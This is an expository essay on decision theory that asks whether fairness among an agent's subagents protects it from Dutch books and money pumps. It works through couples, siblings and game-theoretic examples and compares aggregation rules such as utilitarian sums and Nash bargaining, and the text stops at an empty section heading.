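# Fairness among subagents and protection against Dutch books

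## What does it mean to ask whether fairness prevents Dutch books?

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. If a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can be certain of a profit, the agent's beliefs or preferences must be inconsistent. Philosophers have long used this test to argue for rules that beliefs and preferences should follow.

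Most of that work treats the agent as a single thing. But a couple, a firm or an undecided person often looks more like a collection of parts with conflicting preferences. Some recent writing suggests that such an agent can avoid Dutch books by treating its parts fairly. Whether that is true depends heavily on what exactly the claim means.

### A sure loss on the weather

Suppose Ann has a credence (a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1) of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Ann considers $0.60 a fair price, because a 0.6 chance of gaining $0.40 balances a 0.4 chance of losing $0.60, so she buys it. The bookmaker then offers a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, and she pays $0.60 for that one by the same reasoning. She has spent $1.20 on two tickets, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so she will lose $0.20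 whether or not it rains.

| Weather | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| No rain | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |

If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy instead of sell. Ann would take 80 cents for the pair of tickets and owe him a dollar. He can guarantee himself a profit unless her credences add up to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result. The axioms of probability require that no credence falls below 0, that a logically certain proposition gets credence 1, and that for two propositions that can't both be true, the credence in "one or the other" equals the sum of the two credences. The Dutch book theorem states that if the prices at which someone will bet break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny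 and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The converse matters as much as the theorem, because without it Ann might correct her credences and be no safer than before. A claim that fairness protects an agent has the same form as the converse, since both state that meeting a certain condition rules out a guaranteed loss.

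Both results have limits. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets, and someone who obeys all three axioms can still be vulnerable to other Dutch books, for instance if they plan to change their beliefs in odd ways. So immunity is always immunity to some class of bets. The loss is also hypothetical. Ann may never meet a clever bookmaker, she can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the other side of both tickets would hand her a sure gain. The argument shows that she is exposed to a sure loss, and philosophers still dispute how far that exposure alone makes her irrational.

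### A sure loss from going round in circles

Preferences, like beliefs, can conflict with one another. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells an example from the 1950s in which a dean offers a new professor three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the higher rank comes with only a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more.

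He starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean is ready to repeat the trades. This is a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent worse off than it would have been with an option it could have had for free.

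The natural reply is that the professor should look ahead. If he knows that all three offers are coming, he can work out that taking B will lead him to pay for A. His choice at the second step is then between keeping C and ending up with A minus some money, and since he prefers C, he stops there. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the pump and builds others that it doesn't defeat. He also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter not rely on any knowledge the agent lacks, because losing money to someone better informed needn't be a sign of irrationality.

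### The four axioms, and a meaning for "consistent"

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard theory of preference under risk in the 1940s. It concerns prospects, a prospect being a range of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The usual version has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
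- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options must not change which of them the agent prefers.

Write A ≻ B for "the agent prefers A to B", and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Independence then reads:

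If A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for every prospect C and every *p* greater than 0.

By this axiom, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", because tea is better on heads and the outcome on tails is the same. This is hard to dispute for one person, but it is less obvious when two people share the drink, because what one of them gets on tails might seem to affect what the other deserves on heads.

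An agent that obeys all four axioms behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranked prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The professor with the three contracts violates transitivity, so no set of utilities fits his preferences.

Calling an agent consistent could mean that it obeys these axioms or that nobody can exploit it. Gustafsson thinks the two are closely linked, and defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, though for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. But others dispute the link, above all for independence, so it would beg the question to build it into a definition. So we will call an agent consistent if no outsider who knows no more than it does can construct a Dutch book or a money pump against it. The agent should also be willing to accept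 some offers, because one that turns down every offer can't be exploited however badly its attitudes fit together.

### Agents with parts

A subagent is a part of an agent that one can describe as having its own goals, beliefs, or both. In a couple or a firm, the subagents are people, such as two spouses who would like to live in different cities or shareholders with different numbers of votes. In a single person, subagents are a way to model the mind. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* treats a mind as a collection of smaller agents, and Internal Family Systems, a school of therapy, uses a similar model with clients.

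One reason to use the model is that it can explain where inconsistency comes from. Gustafsson cites Kenneth May's 1954 example of someone who judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two of them. Each criterion can rank the options consistently while the person's overall preferences run in a circle, like the professor's. The inconsistency comes from the rule that combines the rankings, so it is reasonable to look for a better rule.

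The idea that the better rule might be a *fair* one comes from recent forum writing. In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant (2022) grouped several methods that maximise a geometric expectation. This is an average that multiplies values instead of adding them, so a zero for anyone makes the whole result zero. He also rejected the independence axiom on grounds of fairness. Richard Ngo's 2025 posts on what he calls coalitional agency explore a related picture, in which agents are composed of subagents that compete and cooperate.

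Garrabrant's post *Respecting your Local Preferences* applies the model to one person. Two thirds of this person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The larger part first proposes to take all the time because it is the majority, but the parts instead bargain their way to a two-to-one split. The person doesn't yet know how much influence they will turn out to have, so the world-saving part then proposes saving the world in the cases where influence is high and playing games in the rest.

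Garrabrant works this out for five possible worlds in which the person's influence rises in equal steps from 1 to 5. If the wish to play games counts as one subagent, indifferent to which world it plays in, the bargain gives it all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and none in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents the wish, because the part of him that wants to play wants to do so in the world he is actually in. So he splits it into five subagents, one for each world, each with a fifteenth of the bargaining power. Games then get all the time in world 1, half in world 2, and a third, a quarter and a fifth in worlds 3, 4 and 5. The person, the total bargaining power of each wish and the bargaining rule are the same in both calculations, so the behaviour differs only because the list of subagents does. A claim that an agent is fair to its parts therefore has to specify what the parts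 are.

The same post is ambiguous about what counts as exploitation, which matters for everything else. Garrabrant writes that none of the preferences are being exploited under the second bargain, whereas a world with no time for games at all would be a sign that some of them were. This is exploitation of one part by another, without a bookmaker. I will call it outside exploitation when an outsider extracts a sure loss from the whole agent, as the dean does, and inside exploitation when one subagent gains at another's expense through lies, threats or broken agreements. (Garrabrant's own use is wider, since a part can end up with nothing in his example without anyone having lied to it.) It would be unsurprising if fairness between subagents ruled out inside exploitation, since that is close to what fairness means. The question about Dutch books is whether fairness also rules out outside exploitation.

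### Three claims that sound alike

Explicit statements of the idea are rare. The clearest is in *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a LessWrong post of December 2025 that tries to rebuild Garrabrant's theory from simple pieces. It describes a "geometrically rational" agent, which chooses by multiplying together its subagents' gains, and considers what happens when such an agent breaks the independence axiom. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, but prefers an even gamble between B and C to an even gamble between A and C. It takes the gamble between B and C, and gets B. A bookmaker then offers to exchange B for A for a small fee. An agent that looks only at the two options in front of it will pay, even though it could have had A for free by picking the other gamble. If the bookmaker also charged it a small fee to switch from the A gamble to the B gamble, it loses money however the gamble turns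 out.

According to the post, a geometrically rational agent turns the bookmaker down because it is trying to be fair to its parts. A list of open questions at the end includes the statement that such agents "avoid Dutch books by adhering to fairness among their sub-parts", with a request for a way to formalise it. The next question is how to make these agents consistent so as to "truly prevent" Dutch books. This is in tension with the previous item, which assumes that fairness already provides the protection. The post contains no proof, and nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the general claim.

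Part of the difficulty is that the sentence about fairness can express at least three different claims.

The question may be whether fairness is *sufficient*, meaning that no agent that treats its subagents fairly can be Dutch booked. This is the strongest claim of practical interest, and a single agent that is fair by a reasonable standard and still loses for certain would disprove it. The claim also needs a definition of fairness that doesn't mention Dutch books. If "fair" partly means that no subagent would ever agree to a sure loss for the whole, the claim is true only by definition.

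The question may be whether fairness is *necessary*, so that unfair agents are always open to exploitation. This looks false. An agent with ten subagents could let one of them, whose beliefs and preferences are perfectly coherent, make every decision and ignore the other nine. That arrangement is unfair, but a bookmaker could exploit the whole agent no more easily than the subagent in charge. Garrabrant's own theory allows such cases. According to *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, he allows ordinary expected-utility maximisers as building blocks, and the parts inside them may exploit one another freely.

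Someone who still feels that the nine neglected subagents are a danger is probably thinking of a claim about *support*, that something other than fairness blocks the bookmaker and fairness helps to keep it in place. The likeliest candidate is a plan. In the example with the gambles, the agent escapes by remembering which gamble it chose and why, and by not reconsidering when B comes up. The post comes close to this when it observes that the agent has to keep track of the strategy it is carrying out to avoid a Dutch book. Tracking the strategy protects the agent, while fairness is its reason for choosing that strategy and perhaps the reason its subagents accept it once the gamble has gone against some of them. Garrabrant points in this direction in *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, where he recalls that his case for Kelly betting, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a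 favourable bet, rested on respecting one's "epistemic subagents" (parts that differ in what they believe) and avoiding internal politics. That remark is about holding an agent together, and internal conflict alone is not enough to create a Dutch book.

The support claim is the most modest of these and the hardest to test. It depends on whether fair terms make subagents keep to an arrangement they could try to overturn, and whether an enforcement mechanism without fairness would hold them to it just as well. A proof about bets won't settle either question.

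## How can subagents that are each consistent be Dutch-booked together?

A group whose members each have consistent beliefs but disagree with one another might provide a counterexample to the sufficiency claim.

Ben and Carla are married and pay for everything out of one account. Ben's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7, and Carla's is 0.4. Each person's credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, so no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against either of them alone. But a bookmaker who deals with both can charge Ben $0.65 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, five cents less than Ben thinks it is worth. The bookmaker can then buy an identical ticket from Carla for $0.45, five cents more than she thinks it is worth.

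| Weather | Ben's bet | Carla's bet | Their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.35 | −$0.55 | −$0.20 |
| No rain | −$0.65 | +$0.45 | −$0.20 |

The two tickets cancel, and the account loses the difference between their prices. Nothing about the arrangement is obviously unfair. Ben and Carla have equal access to the money, neither has lied to or threatened the other, and each made a bet that he or she thought favourable. An outsider has exploited them together even though neither exploited the other.

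### Cutting out the bookmaker

Ben could have bought his ticket from Carla. Any price between $0.40 and $0.70 suits them both, and at $0.55 he pays ten cents less than the bookmaker charged while she receives ten cents more than the bookmaker paid. The 20 cents stays in the household. (They do need to keep track of who owns which part of the account, or a bet between them would mean nothing.)

One ticket doesn't end the matter, because Ben still thinks rain likelier than Carla does and the bookmaker can come back. They have to go on trading until they would quote the same price for the next ticket. If both cared only about expected money, they would bet until they had nothing left to stake. Suppose instead that each owns $10 of the account and follows the Kelly rule. Someone with wealth *w* and credence *q* who can trade tickets at price *p* then arranges to have *wq*/*p* if it rains and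 *w*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Between them they own $20 whatever the weather, so the price must satisfy

10 × 0.7/*p* + 10 × 0.4/*p* = 20,

which gives *p* = 0.55. Ben buys about six tickets from Carla. He will have $12.73 if it rains and $6.67 if it doesn't, and she will have $7.27 or $13.33. Their credences are still 0.7 and 0.4. But Ben now has so much riding on rain that he would pay only about $0.55 for a little more of the same bet, and Carla wants at least that much to sell it.

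This leaves the bookmaker no guaranteed profit. If he could still guarantee himself one with bets that both would accept, Ben and Carla could make the same bets without him and share the profit, so they wouldn't have finished trading. Economists would call their position Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better for one of them and worse for neither. Nau, in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, treats Pareto efficiency as a form of "no arbitrage", the absence of riskless profits for outsiders. He adds that an inefficient arrangement offers such a profit only if people know about it and trading is cheap.

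The division of the money doesn't have to be fair for this to work. If Ben owned $18 of the $20, the same calculation would give a price of $0.67. Carla's opinion would barely count, and the bookmaker would be shut out just as well. (Whoever forecasts better will also come to own more of the account, and whether that is fair is a separate question.)

### Whose loss is it?

Some people use examples like this one to argue for a much bigger claim, the common prior assumption, which states that rational agents would have the same credences if they had the same information. A bookmaker can make a sure profit from a group that violates this assumption, so they conclude that rational agents must share a prior.

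If a rich man in a betting hall accepts any bet at any odds, a bookmaker can cover whatever bet you make with a better one against him, so that you and the rich man together are certain to lose money. You could avoid this only by never betting. It would be strange to conclude that your beliefs are flawed, since you don't share the rich man's losses. The joint loss is more worrying for partners who pool their gains, because if they pay a bookmaker whenever they disagree, they end up with less than they could have.

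The philosopher David Christensen argued in 1991 that even partners vulnerable to a "double-agent" Dutch book, like the one against Ben and Carla, needn't be irrational. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) discusses his argument. In one of Christensen's cases, he disagrees with his wife about the weather and attributes the disagreement to her pessimism.

Christensen wanted the couple for a comparison with one person at two times. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, works through one of his examples. A woman suspects that she will come to underestimate the chance of some proposition A. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her credence in A will fall to a half or lower, and on the supposition that it does fall, she now gives A a credence of three quarters. A bookmaker sells her two tickets at prices she considers fair:

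- For $1, a ticket that pays $5 if her credence falls.
- For $15, a ticket that pays $20 if A is true, with a refund if her credence doesn't fall.

If her credence doesn't fall, she loses the first dollar and gets the $15 back. If it does fall, she gains $4 on the first ticket but is now willing to sell the second for $10. The bookmaker buys it back at that price, so she loses $5 on it and is again down $1 overall.

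If her later self is replaced with a husband whose credence in A might be that low, the bookmaker has a double-agent Dutch book. The couple may just have started from different but reasonable opinions, so Christensen infers that the loss doesn't show that the woman on her own is irrational either. That standard would be harsh, because a bookmaker could also exploit someone who expects to forget things. Miller recalls W. J. Talbott's example of a person who is sure what she had for breakfast today and expects to be much less sure in a year.

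Miller thinks Christensen is too lenient with the couple. When two people's finances are joined, the bookmaker's gain is a loss for both, and both would want to avoid it if they had a reliable way to agree. He compares them to computer processors that receive conflicting reports and have no trusted referee. Two diners who get different totals for the same bill are in this position. Splitting the difference would assume that both made mistakes that happened to cancel out. But Miller seems to ask for more agreement than the couple needs. Once Ben and Carla agree on a price, the bookmaker can't profit from their disagreement about the weather, even though they never resolve it.

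Hedden (2012) offers a more radical defence in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejecting arguments that infer irrational preferences from losses over time. One of his cases is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20, he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, he prefers to make his own donation whatever he does at the other age. But at each age he would also rather make neither donation than both, because together they cancel out and use up his inheritance.

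Hedden sees this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. People don't usually conclude that either prisoner is irrational, or that the pair is. Hedden thinks the same holds for the nobleman's earlier and later selves, because rationality concerns only the decisions someone can make at a given moment, and neither self can decide on both donations.

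Hedden's argument is about blame, and the nobleman still loses his inheritance. We call an agent consistent only if no outsider can exploit it, so Hedden's conclusion doesn't make an exploitable agent consistent. Hedden also assumes that the earlier self can't bind the later one. He grants that a rational person who could do so would avoid the loss, and that prisoners would cooperate if they could talk and decide together what to do, as Ben and Carla can at breakfast.

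Rabinowicz gives these arguments a use that doesn't depend on blame. He argues that a logically competent agent who prefers more money to less can be led into a certain loss only if she decides on offers separately. If she considered the whole package, she would see that refusing everything was better whatever happened. So he takes a Dutch book argument to show that an agent who decides on offers separately should satisfy the rule in question. Rabinowicz is writing about individuals, but his point also applies to the couple. If Ben and Carla looked at both tickets together, they would see that they were buying for $0.65 what they were selling for $0.45.

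The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that ignoring one's options is already irrational, so the fault lies in deciding piecemeal, and the argument doesn't support the rules about belief. Rabinowicz answers that everyone leaves most combinations of their options unconsidered. He does think it is artificial to decide separately on several offers made at the same moment, whereas deciding separately over time is a fact of life. But an agent with parts may quite naturally decide separately even on simultaneous offers. For example, two departments of a firm can each accept an offer on the same morning without knowing about the other's.

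### What an outsider can win from the players of a game

Ben and Carla disagree about the weather, which neither controls. Subagents can also have conflicting expectations about one another, and what one should do may depend on what the others will do. Nau and McCardle (1990) extend the Dutch book to this situation in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*.

They imagine an observer who makes side bets with the players of a game with known payoffs. If a player chooses strategy *j* when he could have chosen *k*, they assume he will also accept a bet that pays him

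*u*(*j*, *s*) − *u*(*k*, *s*),

where *s* stands for what the other players do and *u* is his payoff. The bet applies only if he plays *j*, and he owes the observer money if *k* would have done better. She can choose how large to make each such bet and can bet with every player at once. An outcome of the game is *jointly coherent* if no combination of these bets wins her money at that outcome without risking a loss at another.

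In one of their examples, two players called Row and Column have the payoffs below, with Row's first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 2, 2 (observer wins 0) | 1, 1 (observer wins 1) |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 1 (observer wins 2) | 0, 2 (observer wins 1) |

Top always earns Row one more than Bottom. Right is the better choice for Column only if Row plays Bottom, so a Column who plays Right is relying on Row to choose badly. The observer makes a double-sized bet against Bottom and a single-sized bet against Right. If Row plays Bottom and Column plays Right, the observer collects 2 from Row and pays Column 1. If Row plays Top and Column plays Right, she collects 1 from Column. She breaks even at Top and Left and profits at every other outcome. Column's beliefs may be consistent on their own, since Right is a sensible choice if Column expects Row to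 play Bottom.

In another of their games, no strategy is foolish. Row would play Top if he expected Right, and Column would play Right if he expected Bottom. Row would play Bottom if he expected Left, and Column would play Left if he expected Top. Some belief about the opponent therefore justifies each of these four choices, but a player who makes one is relying on outguessing someone who is trying to outguess him. The observer can arrange her bets so that she never loses and wins whenever either player makes one of these choices. The only jointly coherent outcome is the remaining one, in which both players choose a safe middle strategy.

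Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, something like a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and everyone knows the probabilities of the recommendations. No player can expect to gain by ignoring his recommendation while the others follow theirs. Nau and McCardle also prove that every finite game has at least one jointly coherent outcome, so the players can always deny the observer her profit.

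Robert Aumann had already argued that rational players end up in a correlated equilibrium, but he assumed that they share a prior. Nau and McCardle instead start from the absence of sure profits and prove that the players must act as if they shared a prior, even if they have never compared their beliefs. Ben and Carla similarly quote a single price after trading. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau 1992) extends the idea to games in which players are also uncertain about one another's attributes.

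Nau and McCardle treat a bet that any player accepts as a bet that the group has accepted. They therefore assume that a loss to the group counts against its members, which Christensen disputes. Their condition also does not depend on fairness. Suppose two spouses prefer different cities. Living together in her city is worth 3 to her and 1 to him, living together in his is worth 1 to her and 3 to him, and living apart is worth 0 to both. If they always live in her city, neither would gain by moving out alone, so this is a correlated equilibrium and the observer can win nothing. Tossing a coin to choose the city they both live in looks fairer, but it gives them no extra protection.

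### Equal votes and a single vote

A group can also avoid separate decisions by adopting a rule that settles what the whole group does. An obviously fair rule is one vote each. Suppose that three siblings with a shared holiday fund rank their options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | City | Mountains | Coast |
| Eve | Mountains | Coast | City |
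| Finn | Coast | City | Mountains |

As with May's three criteria, each ranking is consistent but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three siblings prefer the mountains to the coast, two prefer the city to the mountains, and two prefer the coast to the city. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the siblings have booked the coast, a broker can charge them $20 to switch to the mountains, $20 to switch to the city and $20 to switch back to the coast. A majority approves every switch as long as the fees are too small to change anyone's ranking.

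Foresight saved the professor from the dean in the simplest money pump, but it doesn't save the siblings if the broker keeps repeating his offers. Rabinowicz describes a pump with three rounds in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent has turned down. Suppose the siblings face this pump and reason backwards from the last round, where a majority will want whatever switch is on offer. In the middle round, they know that one more switch is coming. If they have already switched once, they are choosing between the coast for $60 in fees and the city for $40, and Eve and Finn vote for the coast. If they haven't, they are choosing between the city for $40 and the mountains for $20, and Dan and Finn vote for the city. Either way, they switch. In the first round, they can foresee both later switches, so they are again choosing between the coast for $60 and the city for $40, and Eve and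 Finn win. Although the siblings foresee all of this, they finish with the holiday they started with and $60 less.

So an agent can give its parts an equal say and still lose for certain. If equal votes are enough for fairness, fairness isn't sufficient for consistency. No single vote overrides a unanimous preference, and the harm comes only from the sequence. If the three siblings voted once on the whole sequence, all three would rather refuse every switch than accept every switch. A rule that costs all three siblings money could be called unfair for that reason, but a definition of fairness that ruled out the loss would have to apply to whole sequences of decisions. It would then be hard to tell how much of the protection came from fairness and how much from deciding everything at once.

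If Dan decides alone, he pays $20 for the mountains and another $20 for the city, his favourite, and then stops. He has paid for something he wanted, and nobody offered it to him for less. Similarly, if Ben alone controls the account, the bookmaker can't buy a rain ticket for $0.45, because Ben won't sell below $0.70. Eve, Finn and Carla count for no more than the nine neglected subagents did earlier, yet the group is just as safe, so fairness isn't necessary for protection either.

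Dictatorship protects the group only while the dictator has complete control. If Eve can also change the booking on her own authority, she will pay to switch from the city to the coast, Dan will pay twice to get back to the city, and the broker can money-pump the group again.

The contrast between voting and dictatorship is an instance of a general result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, to which Miller briefly compares the problem of reaching consensus. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

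- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but sometimes produces a cycle. Dictatorship never produces one, but it violates the last condition. Arrow's theorem, however, covers only rules based on rankings. The siblings' votes ignore how strongly each of them feels, and a rule that took this into account could treat them all alike without producing a cycle.

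## What could fairness between subagents mean?

Economists have proposed many rules that take the strength of preferences into account, and several could reasonably be called fair. *Fairness*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes a fair process as one in which "no part is privileged, along some measure". The page doesn't specify the measure, and different measures lead to very different decisions.

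### Alice, Bob and two cities

Garrabrant illustrates his theory with a married couple choosing a city to settle in. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California that he wants far more than either. Garrabrant gives no numbers, so the utilities in this table are invented.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

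Suppose for now that only Atlanta and Boston are open. The couple can pick a city or leave the choice to a lottery. If *p* is the chance of Atlanta, their expected utilities are

Alice: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

Bob: *p* × 0.1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.3 = 0.3 − 0.2*p*.

Raising *p* always helps Alice and hurts Bob, so every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is Pareto-efficient. Efficiency was enough to protect Ben and Carla from the bookmaker, but it doesn't determine where Alice and Bob should live.

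### Adding up the utilities

The simplest rule gives every subagent the same weight and chooses the option with the largest sum,

*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ.

Fairness here means that a gain matters equally whoever receives it. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), this is the most commonly accepted way to combine preferences across the social sciences, decision theory and philosophy. For Alice and Bob, the sum is 0.8 + 0.3*p*, which is largest when *p* = 1, so they move to Atlanta. Alice gains 0.5 from the move, while Bob loses only 0.2.

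John Harsanyi gave two well-known arguments for adding utilities. One is a 1955 theorem, which Karni and Weymark (2024) restate in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. Suppose each individual and the group obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group prefers one option to another whenever at least one member does and none has the opposite preference. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so equal weights need a further argument.

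Harsanyi also argues that a fair judge should choose as if behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which member of the group they will be. A judge who expects to be each member with equal probability will maximise average utility, which is equivalent to maximising the sum. But John Rawls used the veil to argue for absolute priority for whoever is worst off. Stefánsson (2019) adds that a judge who dislikes unknown probabilities would favour a kind of egalitarianism that differs from both. So although the veil prevents judges from favouring themselves, the rule they choose still depends on their attitude to uncertainty.

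Another problem is that the sum depends on the units of utility. If Bob's utilities were 1, 3 and 10 instead of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, they would represent the same preferences, but the sum would be 3.5 − 1.5*p*, and the couple would move to Boston.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

One remedy is to rescale each subagent's utility so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, and then add:

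scaled utility = (utility − worst) / (best − worst).

Economists call this relative utilitarianism. It gives the distance from worst to best the same weight for everyone. With two cities, Alice's scaled utility is *p* and Bob's is 1 − *p*. The sum is 1 whatever they do, so the rule ranks all their options equally.

Karni and Weymark derive the scaled sum by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's assumptions. They use probabilities to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Each option is as good for that person as some gamble between his best and worst outcomes, and the strength of his preference is the difference between the two gambles' chances of the best outcome. The axiom requires the group to be indifferent when two members have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Alice and Bob are each comparing their best city with their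 worst, so both preferences have strength 1 and the axiom applies. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that treating these strengths as comparable between people is an ethical judgement. That judgement could be wrong if Bob cares less than Alice about where he lives.

The scaled sum also depends on which options set the ends of the scale. If California counts, even though the couple can't go there, Bob's best outcome is worth 1 and his worst 0.1. Boston is then only two ninths of the way up his scale, while Alice's scale still has Atlanta at the top and Boston at the bottom, so Atlanta wins by 1 to 0.22. If they instead add Detroit, which is worth 0 to both of them, Atlanta scores 1 for Alice and 0.33 for Bob, while Boston scores 0.5 and 1, so Boston wins by 1.5 to 1.33. Adding Detroit decides where they live, even though neither of them would ever choose it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) raises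 this objection, which goes back to Arrow, and its own measure avoids the problem by using only Pareto-efficient options to set the scale.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the scaled sum from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives two versions of it, depending on which condition it weakens. Only the available options set the scale in the first version, which lets the group's ranking depend on which options are available. The second version lets the ranking depend on how members feel about unavailable options, so every possible option is used to set the scale.

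They use an example from Pearce to show why closed options can matter. Under one plan, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If only these two plans set the scale for each child's utility, the sum favours the extra toy by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes the possibility of each of the four dying instead, the extra toy counts for almost nothing. This is a good reason to look beyond the open options, though somebody then has to decide which possibilities to include.

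### Dividing the gains from agreement

John Nash approached the problem as a bargain. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect if they can gain by cooperating and either can refuse. What each gets without an agreement is the disagreement point. Writing *x* for a subagent's expected utility and *d* for its utility at the disagreement point, the Nash rule chooses the option that maximises

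(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

Suppose that without an agreement Alice and Bob would separate, and that each values this at 0. The product is then

(0.5 + 0.5*p*)(0.3 − 0.2*p*) = 0.15 + 0.05*p* − 0.1*p*²,

which is largest at *p* = 0.25. This gives Alice 0.625 and Bob 0.25. The rule compares percentages. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.25 increases Alice's gain by 25% and reduces Bob's by 17%, so it is worth doing. Raising *p* from there to 0.5 would add 20% to hers and take 20% from his, and the product would be lower.

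Nash proved that his is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the choice is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from every side, everyone gains equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of someone's utility doesn't change the choice.
- Contraction independence: if some of the options that the group didn't choose become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

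The couple's case shows how the proof works. By scale invariance, we may multiply Alice's utilities by 1.6 and Bob's by 4. They become 0.8 + 0.8*p* and 1.2 − 0.8*p*, which always add up to 2. Suppose the couple could reach every pair of utilities with a sum of at most 2. Their situations would be interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each should get 1. The real lottery with *p* = 0.25 gives them that, and by contraction independence it is still the right choice when we remove the imaginary options. In these units *p* = 0.25 also maximises the smaller of the two utilities, and no other *p* gives a larger sum. So one can think of the Nash rule as finding units in which the same option maximises both the sum and the smaller utility.

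The rule solves the problem of units, but its result depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose instead that a separation would leave Alice in Boston and Bob in Atlanta, and that they value the cities as before. The disagreement point is now 0.5 for her and 0.1 for him. Their gains are 0.5*p* and 0.2(1 − *p*), and the product is largest at *p* = 0.5. Alice does better than before because she would now get the utility of living in Boston even without an agreement.

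This gives Bob a reason to make threats. If he can credibly lower Alice's disagreement utility from 0.5 to 0, the product becomes proportional to (1 + *p*)(1 − *p*), and the Nash rule sends them to Boston for certain. The result is fair by the rule's standard, but Bob has gained by a threat, which is what inside exploitation means. The forum author Diffractor discusses a related bargaining rule in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. If one party acquires a way to hurt the other, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it, that rule lets the first party demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point, so that each side's fallback is something it would want to do if the talks failed. But there are usually many such equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them.

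Nash interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) distinguishes two ways to read a bargaining rule, as a prediction about negotiators and as advice from an arbitrator. A prediction should reflect any threats people make, but an arbitrator who wants to be fair would probably ignore them, so the two readings can call for different disagreement points.

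### Equal shares of what each could hope for

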